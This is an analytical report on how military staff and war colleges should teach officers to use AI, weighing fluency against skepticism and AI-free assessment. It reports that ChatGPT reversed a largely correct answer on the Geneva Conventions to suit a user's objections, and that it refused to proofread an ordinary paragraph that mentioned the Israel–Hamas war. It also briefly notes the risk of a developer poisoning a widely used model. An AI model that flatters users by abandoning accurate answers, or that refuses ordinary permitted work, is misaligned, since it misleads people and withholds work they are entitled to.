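Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, wants officers to build and test AI at school as well as use it. He made an early version of the case in Task & Purpose in March 2024. *Building a New Brain* (Jensen, 2025) proposes turning classrooms into "battle labs", where students work on real operational problems and the school records how they solve them. The best solutions would help train the military's AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training. Jensen complains that commercial models contain more information about celebrities than about Clausewitz. Under his plan, the schools would become smaller and more selective, and the money saved on administrators and faculty would go to AI licences and data collection.

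Recording student work is the riskier half of this proposal. Nobody carries out a student's campaign plan, so the "best" solution is the one that instructors preferred or that did well in a wargame. A model trained on such solutions would learn the instructors' preferences and pass them on to later students as machine advice. This would work against Jensen's own aim of getting officers beyond stale "schoolhouse" solutions. Devine and Graham worry instead that a small elite would leave the wider force unprepared.

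Lacey supports the battle labs but thinks Jensen's plan has a "crippling flaw" because it leaves no time to teach students what they need to know before they do research. If officers spend the whole year on narrow problems, they will miss the broad knowledge their later jobs require. He would have AI teach the basics for two hours a day, several days a week, finishing at ten in the morning. Students would move on only after showing they had mastered each part, and would have the rest of the day for Jensen's projects, case studies and wargames. His proposal depends on AI teaching as fast as he claims.

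A more detailed version of the plan partly answers the objection. In *The Classroom Is a Battle Lab*, Jensen keeps reading, discussion and writing, and insists that students need an analytical grounding before they enter a lab. They would learn methods and run short map exercises early in the year, take on longer problems in the middle, and work for a real command near the end, in a sprint of a week to a month. The simplest labs would take only one or two seminar periods. It is still unclear whether ten months is long enough for all this, and Jensen admits that faculty need months to design the longer labs.

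In the same article, Jensen explains more clearly than any other fluency advocate what students should learn from AI. Students would build agents that collect evidence, compare courses of action and track assumptions. He writes that the educational value lies in configuring the tool, checking its sources, understanding how it fails and deciding where a person should review its work. An officer who could do all that would have most of what this report calls skepticism. But catching the tool's mistakes isn't on Jensen's list of what faculty should assess, which includes framing the problem, using evidence responsibly and adapting under critique.

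Marine Corps University has started to put some of these ideas into practice. Tracy and Jensen describe moving students into secure rooms for a classified curriculum on operations in every domain, including sea, space and cyberspace. By graduation, a lieutenant colonel should be able to coordinate several joint task forces. Faculty are retraining too, with historians attending space camp to learn orbital mechanics and an instructor who is presenting a paper on the Russo-Japanese War also taking a course for modern maritime commanders. Jensen earlier talked of saving money on faculty, but now pleads for civilian professors to be trained instead of fired.

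AI is a small part of these reforms, although the university has experimented with it since 2018, when it began using wargame tournaments to generate data for machine-generated courses of action. The technical teaching may do more to help officers judge an AI planner, because an officer who knows how much fuel a force burns can spot an impossible plan without knowing anything about language models.

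Students in the pilot program supported wargames for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research agency, and worked on real fleet problems. Tracy and Jensen report that students under the new approach linked military actions to objectives better than earlier cohorts did. That is the reformers' own impression, and a better measure, which they name, is what commanders say about the graduates. They also say that history, theory and civil-military relations will stay in the curriculum. Paul Van Riper, the university's first president, doubts that they have the balance right in a reply carried by Compass Points in *Decision Time*.

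### "Senior Military Colleges" in the AI Action Plan

Jensen and Lacey both present their proposals as ways to carry out White House policy. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the US Defense Department make "our Senior Military Colleges" into hubs of AI research, development and talent building. Jensen took this as a call to rethink education for senior officers. Lacey quoted it as if it concerned the war colleges and suggested extending it to the rest of PME. The trade publication Breaking Defense also reported it as a task for the war colleges.

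In American law, the term refers instead to the six senior military colleges named in Title 10 (*Armed Forces*) of the U.S. Code: Texas A&M University, Norwich University, the Virginia Military Institute, The Citadel, Virginia Tech and the University of North Georgia. These schools grant civilian degrees and have corps of cadets, where undergraduates can train to become officers. Title 10 calls the war colleges "senior level service schools" and the staff colleges "intermediate level service schools".

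The plan doesn't define the term, so its drafters could have used it loosely. But they also wanted AI courses "throughout majors", which fits undergraduates much better than colonels. At least two of the six colleges took the plan as addressed to them. Cogbill's *Amazon Selects Corps to Pilot AI Training* describes a program for Virginia Tech cadets and civilian students as a direct response to the plan. Its second phase offered four four-hour sessions to just over 30 students. The Citadel also responded to the plan, with a series of AI panels, workshops and lectures.

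So Lacey and Jensen can't cite the line as a White House mandate for the war colleges, and even for the six colleges it is only a recommendation. Other parts of the plan would support their case better. The White House also recommended AI talent programs for the Defense Department's workforce, and access to advanced language models, with suitable training, for federal employees whose work could benefit. Neither recommendation addresses whether a war college should drop graded essays or turn its seminars into labs, so those ideas have to be judged on their merits.

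The cadets whom the line does reach complicate one of Lacey's arguments. He sees no need for officers to prove they can work without AI, because they have done so their whole careers. A cadet who learns with AI at Virginia Tech now will enter staff college in the late 2030s without that experience.

### Learning a tool's limits by using it

Advocates of fluency argue that people learn what a tool does badly by using it. Officers who lack that practice will misuse AI or ignore it. If a rival's officers did neither, they would plan faster and better. The advocates conclude that military colleges should give students a great deal of practice with AI before a war.

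Even Woessner (2025), a critic of Lacey, supports the claim that people learn by using AI. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, he explains that he learned ChatGPT's limits through many hours of experiment, although he also saw Army War College students defer to it. But using a tool teaches people about its errors only if they discover them. A student can check a citation in a minute but may never learn that a plan for a river crossing was bad, because no division will carry it out. Devine and Graham's students had used AI a lot and still handed in its mistakes, though instructors would be more likely to notice careless users than careful ones.

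Joyce's grading scheme addresses this by giving people many low-risk cases to judge. The US Defense Department wants an "AI-first" force, and Joyce argues that faculty should question an AI's recommended grades hundreds of times before anyone asks commanders to question its recommended targets. However, the teachers would get most of this practice and the students very little.

Joyce also had Athena simulate 50 graders, some strict and some lenient, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Some of that disagreement comes from the instructions to be strict or lenient. Agreement among the graders isn't very reassuring, since all 50 run on one model and can share its blind spots. His team partly addressed this problem by adding 50 more graders on a second company's model.

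Lessons about a tool's limits also go out of date. Lacey found that rapid improvement "made a hash" of his early decisions about AI, and a 30-point guide his students wrote for their classmates was obsolete before the year ended. An officer who has memorised the weaknesses of this year's model may distrust next year's on tasks it does well. The habit of testing each new tool on problems with known answers would last longer, and Jensen's labs come closer to teaching it than Lacey's unrestricted use does.

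The next claim is that unpractised officers will misuse AI or ignore it. This fits the Marine Corps trial, where frustrated students often ignored the software. Jensen says that students who hear too much hype either expect too much of AI or tune out, though he offers no data. But practised users also misuse AI. And if four hours of teaching is enough to get officers building agents, basic fluency takes little time to teach. Colleges have no good excuse for withholding it, but it hardly justifies abandoning graded writing for a whole year.

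The claim about rivals is the hardest to check. Devine and Graham write that adversaries use AI to streamline command and even leave some important decisions to algorithms, but give no evidence of how well those adversaries train their officers. A rival that leaves such decisions to algorithms may be relying on them too much, which would give American planners a weakness to exploit.

Still, the argument holds even if a competent rival is only a possibility, and ignoring AI does more harm as the tools improve. If an AI planner is usually right, an officer who rejects all its advice makes more mistakes than one who follows all of it. That is a strong reason to give officers practice with AI. But an officer who can tell good advice from bad does better still, and neither Lacey nor Jensen has yet shown that his students are learning to do that.

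## The case for skepticism and independent judgment

People whose priority is protecting officers' judgment make four arguments, often without distinguishing them. The first is that officers learn to judge only by practising without help, and the second is that nobody can check work they couldn't do themselves. The third is that a staff that relies on one model shares its blind spots, and the fourth is that the commander who signs an order has to answer for it. These arguments rest on different facts, so refuting one doesn't refute the others, and they call for different teaching.

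Few of these critics want to ban AI. David Guthrie wrote a gloomy essay on intellectual dependency for The Cove, the Australian Army site, but he thinks staffs should use AI to aid their thinking. *GPT* (Pyle, 2025), a US Army article, predicts the death of creativity and critical thinking but still allows AI for research help and condensing text. In Europe, Gallitelli credits AI with producing plans faster and easing the load on staffs, and Hochfellner accepts that it can imitate parts of operational planning. Both warn mainly against relying on it uncritically. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, wants leaders to master AI. In Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know*, he compares it to the M16 rifles that American troops received in Vietnam with little training and no cleaning kits. The rifles jammed in firefights. This example supports the case for fluency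 at least as well, since those soldiers needed to know their equipment better.

The critics' argument can hold even if officers plan no better than machines, so a better AI planner would not answer it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that their worry applies even when AI makes decisions more accurate.

### Judgment as a habit

*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) starts from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. Some of this ability is inborn, and the rest comes from education, experience and repeated practice in making one's own decisions. An officer who adopts a machine's recommendation misses some of that practice.

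Ringquist and Thompson teach at Fort Leavenworth, where their colleagues built the AI wargame. They make a similar argument from Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, by practising them. One of those virtues is practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and choose well, which can't be reduced to rules. On this view, a staff officer who accepts twenty recommendations without examining them has missed twenty chances to practise deliberating and has practised deferring instead.

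Pyle, an Army captain who edits the service's logistics bulletin, compares small writing tasks to lifting light weights. Pyle thinks officers who can't write an email, an award or a weekly situation report without AI won't be ready to build an order. The comparison assumes that small tasks train the skills that an order requires. A situation report does have something in common with an order, because the writer has to decide what the commander needs to know, but an award citation has very little. Pyle also describes students whose papers cited AI properly but contained no analysis of their own. This problem is more serious, because the analysis was the point of the assignment.

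In Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense argues that small tasks matter because people who hand all their low-stakes thinking to AI can practise only in crises. The writer remembers days with as many as thirteen meetings, when the walk to the room was often the only time to read the papers. Someone with that schedule needs to have developed judgment beforehand. The writer accepts that people can safely give up some skills, but wants officials to decide which ones.

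Guthrie calls the effort of working through a problem "productive struggle", and fears that staffs who lose it will become "validators rather than thinkers". He also argues that a force that copies an enemy by making decisions at machine speed competes on the enemy's terms. This argument is less convincing as a general rule, because speed sometimes wins, and Guthrie grants that deciding faster than an adversary is valuable.

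*The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education* (Woessner, 2026) reports Lacey's retort that officer education is not "grade school". This is a good reply about reading and writing, but it is weak about campaign planning because majors' earlier schooling was mostly tactical. Many have never planned for a division, let alone a joint force, and they would learn the basics of doing so at staff college.

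The reply will also get weaker as today's cadets move up the ranks. In *AI and Critical Thinking*, the defence scholar Frank Hoffman (2026) worries mainly about today's undergraduates. If they lean heavily on AI, he expects the services to commission officers with "flabby thinking" who are less able to challenge a model's output. He describes critical thinking as exploring the evidence on a problem and exposing the assumptions and biases that may influence one's judgment, so it involves skepticism of one's own ideas as well as a machine's.

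None of these writers has measured judgment in officers, and their evidence on skill loss comes mostly from studies of civilians. The claim that judgment forms only through unaided practice also goes too far. Chess players train with programs far stronger than themselves and still improve. But they find out quickly whether a move was bad, and they play their tournaments without the program. Staff college students get quick feedback and unaided tests only if the faculty arranges them.

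### Checking what the machine produces

Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, asks Army leaders to draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks machines should take over, which ones people and machines should share, and which ones soldiers must still be able to do alone. Soldiers need that last set of skills both to fight when the system is down and to recognise flawed output when it is running. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's transformation command, similarly says that people need to be able to critique what AI shows them, or a false picture may fool them.

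Stenson (2026) reports in *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* that an AI tool used by the US Army's doctrine writers based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual. The user noticed only because he or she was an expert on the topic. Richard Creed, who directs the doctrine office, wants humans to review every line that a language model produces, and says this requires people who "know their business". But the case is mild, because a beginner told to check the date of every manual could have caught the error. A mistake in reasoning would be a harder test, and Stenson gives no count of mistakes that got past the experts.

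One objection is that commanders have always approved work they couldn't do themselves. An infantry general may not be able to calculate how much cargo a port can handle, but can ask the logistics officer what happens if a crane breaks. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one. The major with the river crossing can check whether the division has enough bridging units for the plan without being able to design a crossing.

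Omissions are harder to catch than arithmetic errors. To notice that something is missing from a plan, an officer needs to know what a complete plan would contain, and the quickest way to learn that is by making plans. Even officers with that experience can miss things, as the Army War College students did when they left Taiwan out of a crisis with China. So the claim that nobody can check work they couldn't do is too strong for arithmetic but nearly right for omissions and bad assumptions.

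Better software will weaken this argument. If an AI planner becomes much better than any officer, even an expert may not be able to see its remaining mistakes, and more unaided practice won't help. Officers would then need other checks, such as testing a plan's assumptions one at a time or comparing tools from different companies. They would still need to understand the results, but that may take less knowledge than writing the plan.

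### One model for the whole staff

Suppose each of five officers has a 30 percent chance of overlooking a particular threat. If they think independently, all five will overlook it about once in 400 cases. If they instead all start from one model's answer, the model overlooks the threat 10 percent of the time, and none of them looks further, all five will overlook it once in ten cases, even though the model overlooks it less often than any one of the officers would.

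Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this kind of dependence "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it reduces the variety of thinking that staffs need to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. Hay cites studies in which people who used generative AI produced more polished work but more similar solutions. Hay also describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists talked less before deciding than crews with paper ones, and followed wrong cues more often. If a staff talks less for the same reason, a colleague who has noticed a threat may not get the chance to mention it.

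A model can also narrow how a staff frames a problem. A War on the Rocks essay on operational thinking describes an Anglo-American tradition of breaking an enemy down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities, which fits well with AI, and a German tradition built on different concepts. The Leavenworth students who used AI to map an adversary's source of strength were working in the Anglo-American tradition. If every officer in an allied headquarters did the same, the staff might lose the benefit of allies trained to see the problem differently. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that models' step-by-step style can also discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions.

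Hay warns that similar outputs make units easier for an enemy to anticipate. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model, give it a scenario and a published doctrine manual, and see which plans it tends to produce. Without the staff's classified information or prompts, an enemy's forecast would be rough, but the enemy could run the scenario a thousand times.

Tampering would be worse. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said he feared that users would come to depend on one untrustworthy tool and that a rogue developer could poison it. Michael was defending the government's break with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But the problem extends beyond one company. Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) describes an "algorithmic supply chain" that is very hard to audit, partly because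 openly distributed models are hard to trace as they spread. GenAI.mil now offers models from several companies, which helps, but those companies train on much of the same public text, so their models may still make some of the same mistakes.

Hoffman gives the best reply, even though he shares many of the skeptics' worries. Human staffs don't think independently either, because their members share careers, doctrine and schooling, and defer to rank. A language model has no rank to protect, and Hoffman thinks a good one could counter groupthink by acting as a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan.

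In the example above, suppose the officers' common training leads all five to miss the threat at once in 15 percent of cases. The human staff would then miss it more often than the model does. If the officers think first and then ask the model what they have overlooked, they miss only the threats that both they and the model miss, provided they heed its answer. So the case against a shared model depends on how independent the officers are, and on whether they consult it before or after forming their own views. It gives a college good reason to vary its tools and teams, but little reason to remove the tools.

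### Whoever signs the order answers for it

Ringquist and Thompson begin with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They say that a person who designs an AI system to choose the track, instead of pulling a lever, is still responsible for the death. The people who use such systems are responsible too. A commander who uses a tool to inform a decision is still responsible for that decision.

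Hay explains why commanders might be tempted to defer to software. A commander who trusts his or her own experience and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the software and is wrong can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Deferring is therefore safer for an ambitious officer, whether or not it is better for the mission. A school can warn students about this incentive but can't remove it, because investigators and promotion boards create it.

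Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that some political and ethical choices become hidden in the software. For example, if a programmer decides how heavily a planning tool weighs civilian harm against speed, the commander is accountable for a choice that he or she never saw.

But commanders are also accountable for rejecting good advice. Ringquist and Thompson concede a similar point when they write that officers who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence, which is also a virtue.

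Commanders have always answered for plans that other people wrote, but they must be able to explain those plans. A commander can ask a staff officer where an estimate came from, and remove an officer who won't say. An AI model can also produce an explanation, but it may not match how the model reached its answer. Guthrie sensibly concludes that a human in the loop has to actively challenge the output and take responsibility for the judgment.

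A college could test for this by having students defend a plan aloud, without the software, and say what would make them abandon it. Lacey, the keenest advocate of AI in the classroom, has proposed tutorials that would do this better than a graded essay does, so his critics should want them too.

### History, strategy and the hours available

Ferguson and Rogers (2026), in *School of War or School of Battle?*, object to the reforms at Marine Corps University for a different reason. They fear that, unless students study longer hours, time spent on the technical side of war will be taken from history and strategy. Their reply to Tracy and Jensen concerns technical study in general, including AI.

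Ferguson and Rogers's main example is the military analyst Jan Bloch, who declared in 1901 that new weapons had made the study of history useless to officers. Bloch wrote that the past was as irrelevant to future war as a caterpillar's experience is to a butterfly. He correctly predicted that modern firepower and trenches would make decisive battle impossible, but Ferguson and Rogers point out that he got this insight from history, above all from the American Civil War.

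Bloch's strategic predictions were badly wrong. He thought states would give up war because it was no longer profitable, and that no nation could bear its costs for more than a few months. Ferguson and Rogers argue that Thucydides, the Greek historian, could have taught him that honour and fear, as well as interest, cause wars. A broader look at the Civil War might have shown him how long a proud nation will keep fighting. If the generals had listened to Bloch, they would have been better prepared for the battles of 1914 but even less ready for the four years of war that followed.

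A campaign plan can contain the same mistake. A planner may show in detail how to destroy an enemy's air defences and then assume that the enemy will give up. An officer who knows some history is more likely to question that assumption than one who knows only how the software works. A language model trained on Thucydides could also generate objections to it, but somebody would have to think of asking for them.

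Bloch's example also supports the case for fluency. He was right about firepower, and armies that had taken his technical analysis seriously might have lost fewer men in 1914. A general could not have learned from Thucydides what machine guns do to infantry in the open.

Ferguson and Rogers place Bloch in a long line of forecasters who were wrong. Since the 1820s, they write, every generation has heard that some invention would change war beyond recognition. Their list includes a steam-powered machine gun, railways, aircraft, nuclear weapons and precision munitions. Several of these inventions did change what officers had to know, and past failures can't prove that the next forecast will fail. AI also differs from a new weapon because it can do some of the officer's own work. The record does support the narrower claim that no invention so far has made broad study useless.

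Tracy and Jensen don't dispute that, and write that history protects officers against "the hubris of the present". They object that students spend more time on Thucydides and the Civil War than on modern war plans, though they don't say how many hours either subject gets. Both pairs of writers claim the American war schools of the 1920s and 1930s as their model. In *Breadth or Depth*, Wadle and Venable (2025) discuss the same long-running dispute alongside the historian Michael Howard's advice that officers study history in width, depth and context, in that order.

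Ferguson and Rogers think one could make a strong case for teaching *more* strategy and history, since recent American wars produced tactical successes without achieving their political goals. They settle for a modest rule, "First, do no harm", under which colleges may change how they teach tactics and campaign planning in response to AI and drones, but shouldn't take hours from the broader subjects to do it. This rule still allows plenty of work with AI. The Leavenworth wargame would satisfy it because it took place within planning exercises that the college already ran, but a long block of new technical classes would not if it took hours from history. If Lacey could prove that AI frees as many hours as he says, the conflict over time would largely disappear.

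Policy has since moved further towards warfighting. On November 9, 2026, less than six weeks after Ferguson and Rogers published their reply, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an overhaul of the service colleges. *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that his memorandum contains 33 directives, effective immediately. Robert Rubel writes on the naval affairs site CIMSEC that Hegseth wants the schools to use wargames to evaluate how well students make decisions. Graded wargames could suit the skeptics, since a college can run one without AI and see what students decide on their own. But if the college allows AI and scores only the outcome, a student could do well just by following the software.

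## The case for teaching both, with some work done without AI

Matthew Woessner, dean of faculty at one of the National Defense University's colleges, wants officers to learn to work with AI and to prove, at set points in the year, that they can work without it. In October 2025, he answered Lacey's call for unrestricted AI use by proposing a "middle way". He agreed that students will use AI whatever the rules, and that keeping it from them could leave them unprepared. But he argued that he and Lacey get good work from AI because they bring decades of knowledge to it, and that students who take shortcuts won't acquire that knowledge. When he taught statistics at Pennsylvania State University, his students worked out regression slopes with a simple calculator, which he thinks made them better at using statistical software.

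### Woessner's three principles

Woessner would first set aside class time to teach how models reason and how they go wrong, using notorious failures such as the lawyer who filed a brief full of invented cases. He doubts this is enough, so he would also make criticism routine. Whenever students consult AI during a debate, instructors would have them critique the answer as they would a classmate's. Students would ask whether it left out important facts, was fair to both sides, or rested on unstated moral assumptions. They would also ask whether other AI systems describe the dispute differently, and if so, why. Instructors would praise students who find flaws.

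The idea comes from research on politics in American universities, which is Woessner's field. Most professors lean left, but their students mostly keep their own views, partly because they discount teachers who seem to have an agenda. Woessner suspects that students don't discount AI in this way, because it usually sets out several positions in an even tone and seems expert in everything. This is a plausible guess, but students might discount AI for other reasons, including its reputation for making things up.

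His second principle is that students should learn to notice "the programmer's invisible hand", meaning the designers' influence on a model's answers. ChatGPT laid out competing views when he asked whether the United States was justified in dropping atomic bombs on Japan, but it condemned the idea outright when he asked about a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. It also refused to proofread a paragraph of his article that mentioned the war between Israel and Hamas. When he substituted the Second World War, it advised him to cut the reference for the sake of neutrality. He would have students expose such influences by giving different AI systems the same moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice a stray dog to save Michelangelo's *David*, and comparing their choices and reasons.

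Comparing models should teach students that an answer can depend on which company built the model, but it is less useful for explaining why. Woessner writes of rules that programmers create, but a model's habits also come from the text it learned from and from the people who rated its answers in training. Quite possibly nobody at any AI company decided how to weigh a dog against a statue. A planning problem would also suit officers better than the dog and statue question. If two models recommended different crossing sites because one gave more weight to speed and the other to avoiding civilian harm, students would have to work out which site their commander would prefer.

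The third principle is that students must show what they can do without AI. Woessner sat on oral examinations at the Army War College and saw that the examinations made students read. Most students passed, but some failed. An examination at the end of the year comes too late to help students improve, so he wants a series of AI-free checkpoints before it, including multiple-choice tests, handwritten examinations and class discussions. Students would still have other assignments designed around AI.

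### Deference at the Army War College

At the Army War College, Woessner noticed that students readily challenged each other but showed "a strange type of deference" to AI on controversial issues. He writes that the AI rarely gave a definite answer, but its framing of a debate subtly steered students towards one. Devine and Graham repeat the observation and treat it as evidence of a "cognitive vulnerability".

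Woessner was well placed to notice this. His National Defense University staff profile, *Dr. Matthew Woessner*, lists a previous post as the war college's associate provost for research and assessment, and he studies how people form attitudes. He also likes new technology, so he wasn't looking for reasons to distrust AI. But he doesn't say how many students or classes he watched, or which models they used. There are also other possible explanations. Students may challenge a classmate because the classmate will argue back, and they may have accepted the AI's summaries because most were accurate. To know that the framing steered anyone, he would need to know what the students would have concluded without it. He calls their vulnerability "initial", so it may fade with practice, as Lacey would expect.

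The observation is a good reason to watch for deference in a seminar. But it can't show how common deference is or whether it led to worse decisions, so a college shouldn't design a curriculum around it. A teacher could easily run a better test by giving the whole class the same argument, labelled as a classmate's for one half and as ChatGPT's for the other, and counting each half's objections.

### An argument about the Geneva Conventions

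Woessner's longest example of AI misleading people is his conversation with ChatGPT about the atomic bombs. He asked whether one side must still obey the Geneva Convention if the other "completely negates" it and murders millions of civilians. ChatGPT answered yes. Woessner found this jarring and kept objecting until ChatGPT revised its answer to state that gross violations change the other side's obligations. He worries that a student would have believed the first answer.

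That first answer was closer to the law than Woessner's objection. In Article 1 of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* (1949), states undertake to respect the convention "in all circumstances", and the other three 1949 conventions open with the same words. *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2024), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, says a state's duties therefore generally don't depend on whether its enemy complies. Lawyers broadly agree on this for most of the conventions' obligations, though one of the analysis's writers has questioned whether reciprocity has disappeared entirely from the law of war.

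Woessner relied on Articles 2 and 4. Article 2 does contain some reciprocity, but it concerns states that haven't joined the convention. Members are bound towards such a state if it accepts and applies the rules. Article 4 denies protection to the nationals of a state that the convention doesn't bind. Neither article releases a member from its duties because another member has committed atrocities. Woessner could fairly complain that ChatGPT treated a still somewhat disputed point as settled, but he was probably wrong on the main question.

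He and ChatGPT also missed that diplomats adopted this convention on August 12, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The introductory note in *Geneva Convention (IV) on Civilians, 1949*, an online edition of the treaty, explains that the earlier Geneva Conventions dealt only with combatants. No Geneva Convention therefore protected Japanese civilians in 1945, and a legal argument about the bombing has to rest on other law.

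The example therefore illustrates algorithm aversion better than automation bias. An experienced academic who was alert to AI's faults rejected an answer that was largely right. ChatGPT then changed its answer to match his view, which would have wrongly reassured a student in his place. None of the questions Woessner gives his students would have led them to the treaty, where the wording and the date clear up most of the confusion. The easiest improvement to his method would be to add "check the original source". His larger point still holds, since anyone who knew when the convention was written could have ended the argument at the start.

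### Lacey's charge and Woessner's answer

Lacey replied in Small Wars Journal that the middle way is "a disguised excuse to maintain the status quo". He understood Woessner to be proposing that professors limit or forbid AI until students have mastered the basics, and predicted that students would widely ignore such a rule. He insisted that professors do face a binary choice between fully integrating AI into everything they and their students do and risking "academic oblivion".

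Lacey's criticism is partly unfair, because Woessner says that colleges shouldn't ban AI, and his checkpoints would run through the year alongside work that uses it. But Lacey has grounds for saying that Woessner puts mastery first. Woessner compares his plan to teaching children arithmetic before giving them calculators, and writes that students are ready for the technology once they have some mastery of the basics.

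Lacey also has a point about the status quo. Woessner says his compromise preserves traditional instruction and adds material on AI, and the war college didn't introduce its oral examinations to catch AI use. A college could claim to follow the compromise after adding two lectures on AI's flaws and a handwritten test. But if it did everything Woessner suggests, students would dissect AI answers in every discussion and take several tests a year without AI, which would change its seminars a good deal.

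Woessner replied in January 2026 with *The Limits of A.I. in Military Education*, published by RealClearEducation. He opens by again rejecting the choice between a ban and rules so loose that AI replaces "genuine reading, writing, research, and reasoning". He explained that he meant to point out where students are vulnerable and suggest ways to manage this across the curriculum, not to tell teachers how to use AI in particular courses. That is reasonable for a dean, but it makes the middle way hard to test, because very different courses could fit it. Devine and Graham, who are sympathetic, also think his prescriptions need more detail.

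Lacey and Woessner agree more than their tone suggests. Lacey's tutorials and oral examinations in effect test students without AI, and Woessner wants students to become good at using AI. They still disagree mainly about whether experienced officers need to prove basic skills at all. A college could find out by setting a planning task without AI in the first week. If nearly everyone did well, Lacey would be right that further tests of the basics waste officers' time.

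The same early test would help to interpret later ones. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education* (2026), borrow the terms "never-skilling" and "deskilling" from a medical paper to distinguish failing to develop a skill from losing one. Without a result from August, a college can't tell whether a major who does badly in May never knew how to plan for a division, or knew in August and has let AI do it since.

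### Why officers cheat, and what might stop them

Devine and Graham think Lacey and Woessner both overlook why officers use AI when the rules forbid it. They blame convenience, heavy workloads and a military culture that quietly tolerates dishonesty. They base the last claim on *Lying to Ourselves*, a 2015 study in which Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras argued that constant demands to certify compliance had numbed Army officers to giving their word. If so, an officer who routinely signs forms without much thought will sign a pledge about AI the same way.

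They would therefore permit AI in most work, state clear penalties for breaking the remaining rules, and change the incentives. Students who showed mastery in practice would earn better grades or awards, and civilian teachers could earn bonuses or time off. Colleges would assign less reading, since overloaded students are more likely to cheat. Students would write essays in college software that records how the text develops and offers advice.

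The recording would expose someone who pastes in a finished essay, but not someone who retypes one or takes the whole argument from a chatbot. Cutting the reading removes a motive for cheating, but officers may then miss some of the knowledge they need to check AI. Devine and Graham admit that their proposals may fail at some colleges or have effects they haven't foreseen.

They would also replace many existing assessments with a mixture of "AI-proof" and "AI-infused" ones. An AI-proof assessment draws on class discussion, personal experience and judgment on the spot. For example, students might analyse a crisis as it unfolds and then brief it in small groups, as they would to a senior leader. For an AI-infused assessment, Devine and Graham describe a prototype agent that helped students explore courses of action in a planning exercise, then used a rubric to give them feedback on how well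 they had used its capabilities.

The term "AI-proof" is too strong, because a student can type the class discussion and personal experience into a model, and many AI tools can search the day's news. The requirement to answer questions in person is what protects the briefing. The prototype's rubric has a different weakness, because a student can exploit a tool's potential very well and still miss its mistakes. If the agent doesn't detect an error in its plan, its feedback won't mention the error either.

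### What the grade rewards

Officers on a busy ten-month course will put most of their effort into what their teachers reward. If teachers grade only the finished plan, the quickest way to a good mark is to accept the AI's version and tidy it up. If they grade only work done without AI, students may learn to plan, but teachers won't see how they respond to a polished AI recommendation. If teachers praise students only for finding flaws, as Woessner suggests, students may learn to object to everything.

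Suppose a teacher gives each student 20 recommendations, 10 of them faulty. A student who rejects all 20 gets full marks if the teacher counts only the faults caught. If the teacher also gives credit for accepting sound recommendations, that student scores 10 out of 20, the same as one who accepts everything.

With a better tool, perhaps only 2 of the 20 recommendations would be faulty. A student who accepted everything would then score 18 out of 20 without showing any skill, so the teacher should mark faulty and sound recommendations separately. That student would score 0 percent on the faulty ones and 100 percent on the sound ones. But with only two faults to find, one lucky guess would earn a student 50 percent on the faulty recommendations, so the college would have to combine results from exercises across the year.

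Checkpoints that forbid AI measure something different from checkpoints that require it. Without AI, teachers can see what a student knows and can do alone, but not whether the student will defer to AI when using it. A major who writes a sound plan by hand may still approve a bad one from an AI planner. Students can also use AI to prepare for an AI-free test, as Lacey learned when one used it to predict his examination questions.

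When students work with AI, teachers can see how they use it, but a weak student can submit good work by relying on a strong model. Four commercial models passed the US Army War College's oral examination in early 2026, so teachers may learn little about a student from a good answer written with AI. Requiring AI at set points, as the organisers of the Marine Corps trial recommended, wouldn't solve this alone. Teachers would learn more by grading a student's whole conversation with the AI, as Joyce proposed in Small Wars Journal, especially if they already knew where the AI was wrong.

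Colleges also have to decide which tasks to test without AI. Amanda Collazzo, an Air Force major and drone pilot, wrote for the Modern War Institute that schools should restrict AI at times because an enemy may cut officers off from it in war. That is a reason to test tasks that can't wait until the network comes back, such as changing a plan after an attack. Woessner's concern about judgment is a reason to test how students frame a problem and choose their assumptions, even when they have plenty of time. Reid wants leaders to train and assess soldiers against her "competence line", and a college could draw one for planners, presumably with slide formatting on the machine's side.

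Devine and Graham warn that oral examinations are hard to scale, but small colleges can hold some. If three teachers examined each of the Army War College's 384 resident students for an hour, they would spend 1,152 hours. At the official ratio of 3.5 students per teacher, that is about ten and a half hours for each teacher. A college could manage that once or twice a year, but probably not every month, so it would need supervised written tests as well.

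### A river crossing in three stages

A staff college could combine both kinds of checkpoint in one exercise, such as the division's river crossing. In the first stage, students would spend two hours working alone without AI. They would list the plan's assumptions and limits, say what could make it fail, sketch a course of action and hand everything in. The teacher would then learn whether each student knows what a complete plan contains. This stage has to come first because students who have already seen the AI's plan can't show what they would have thought of on their own.

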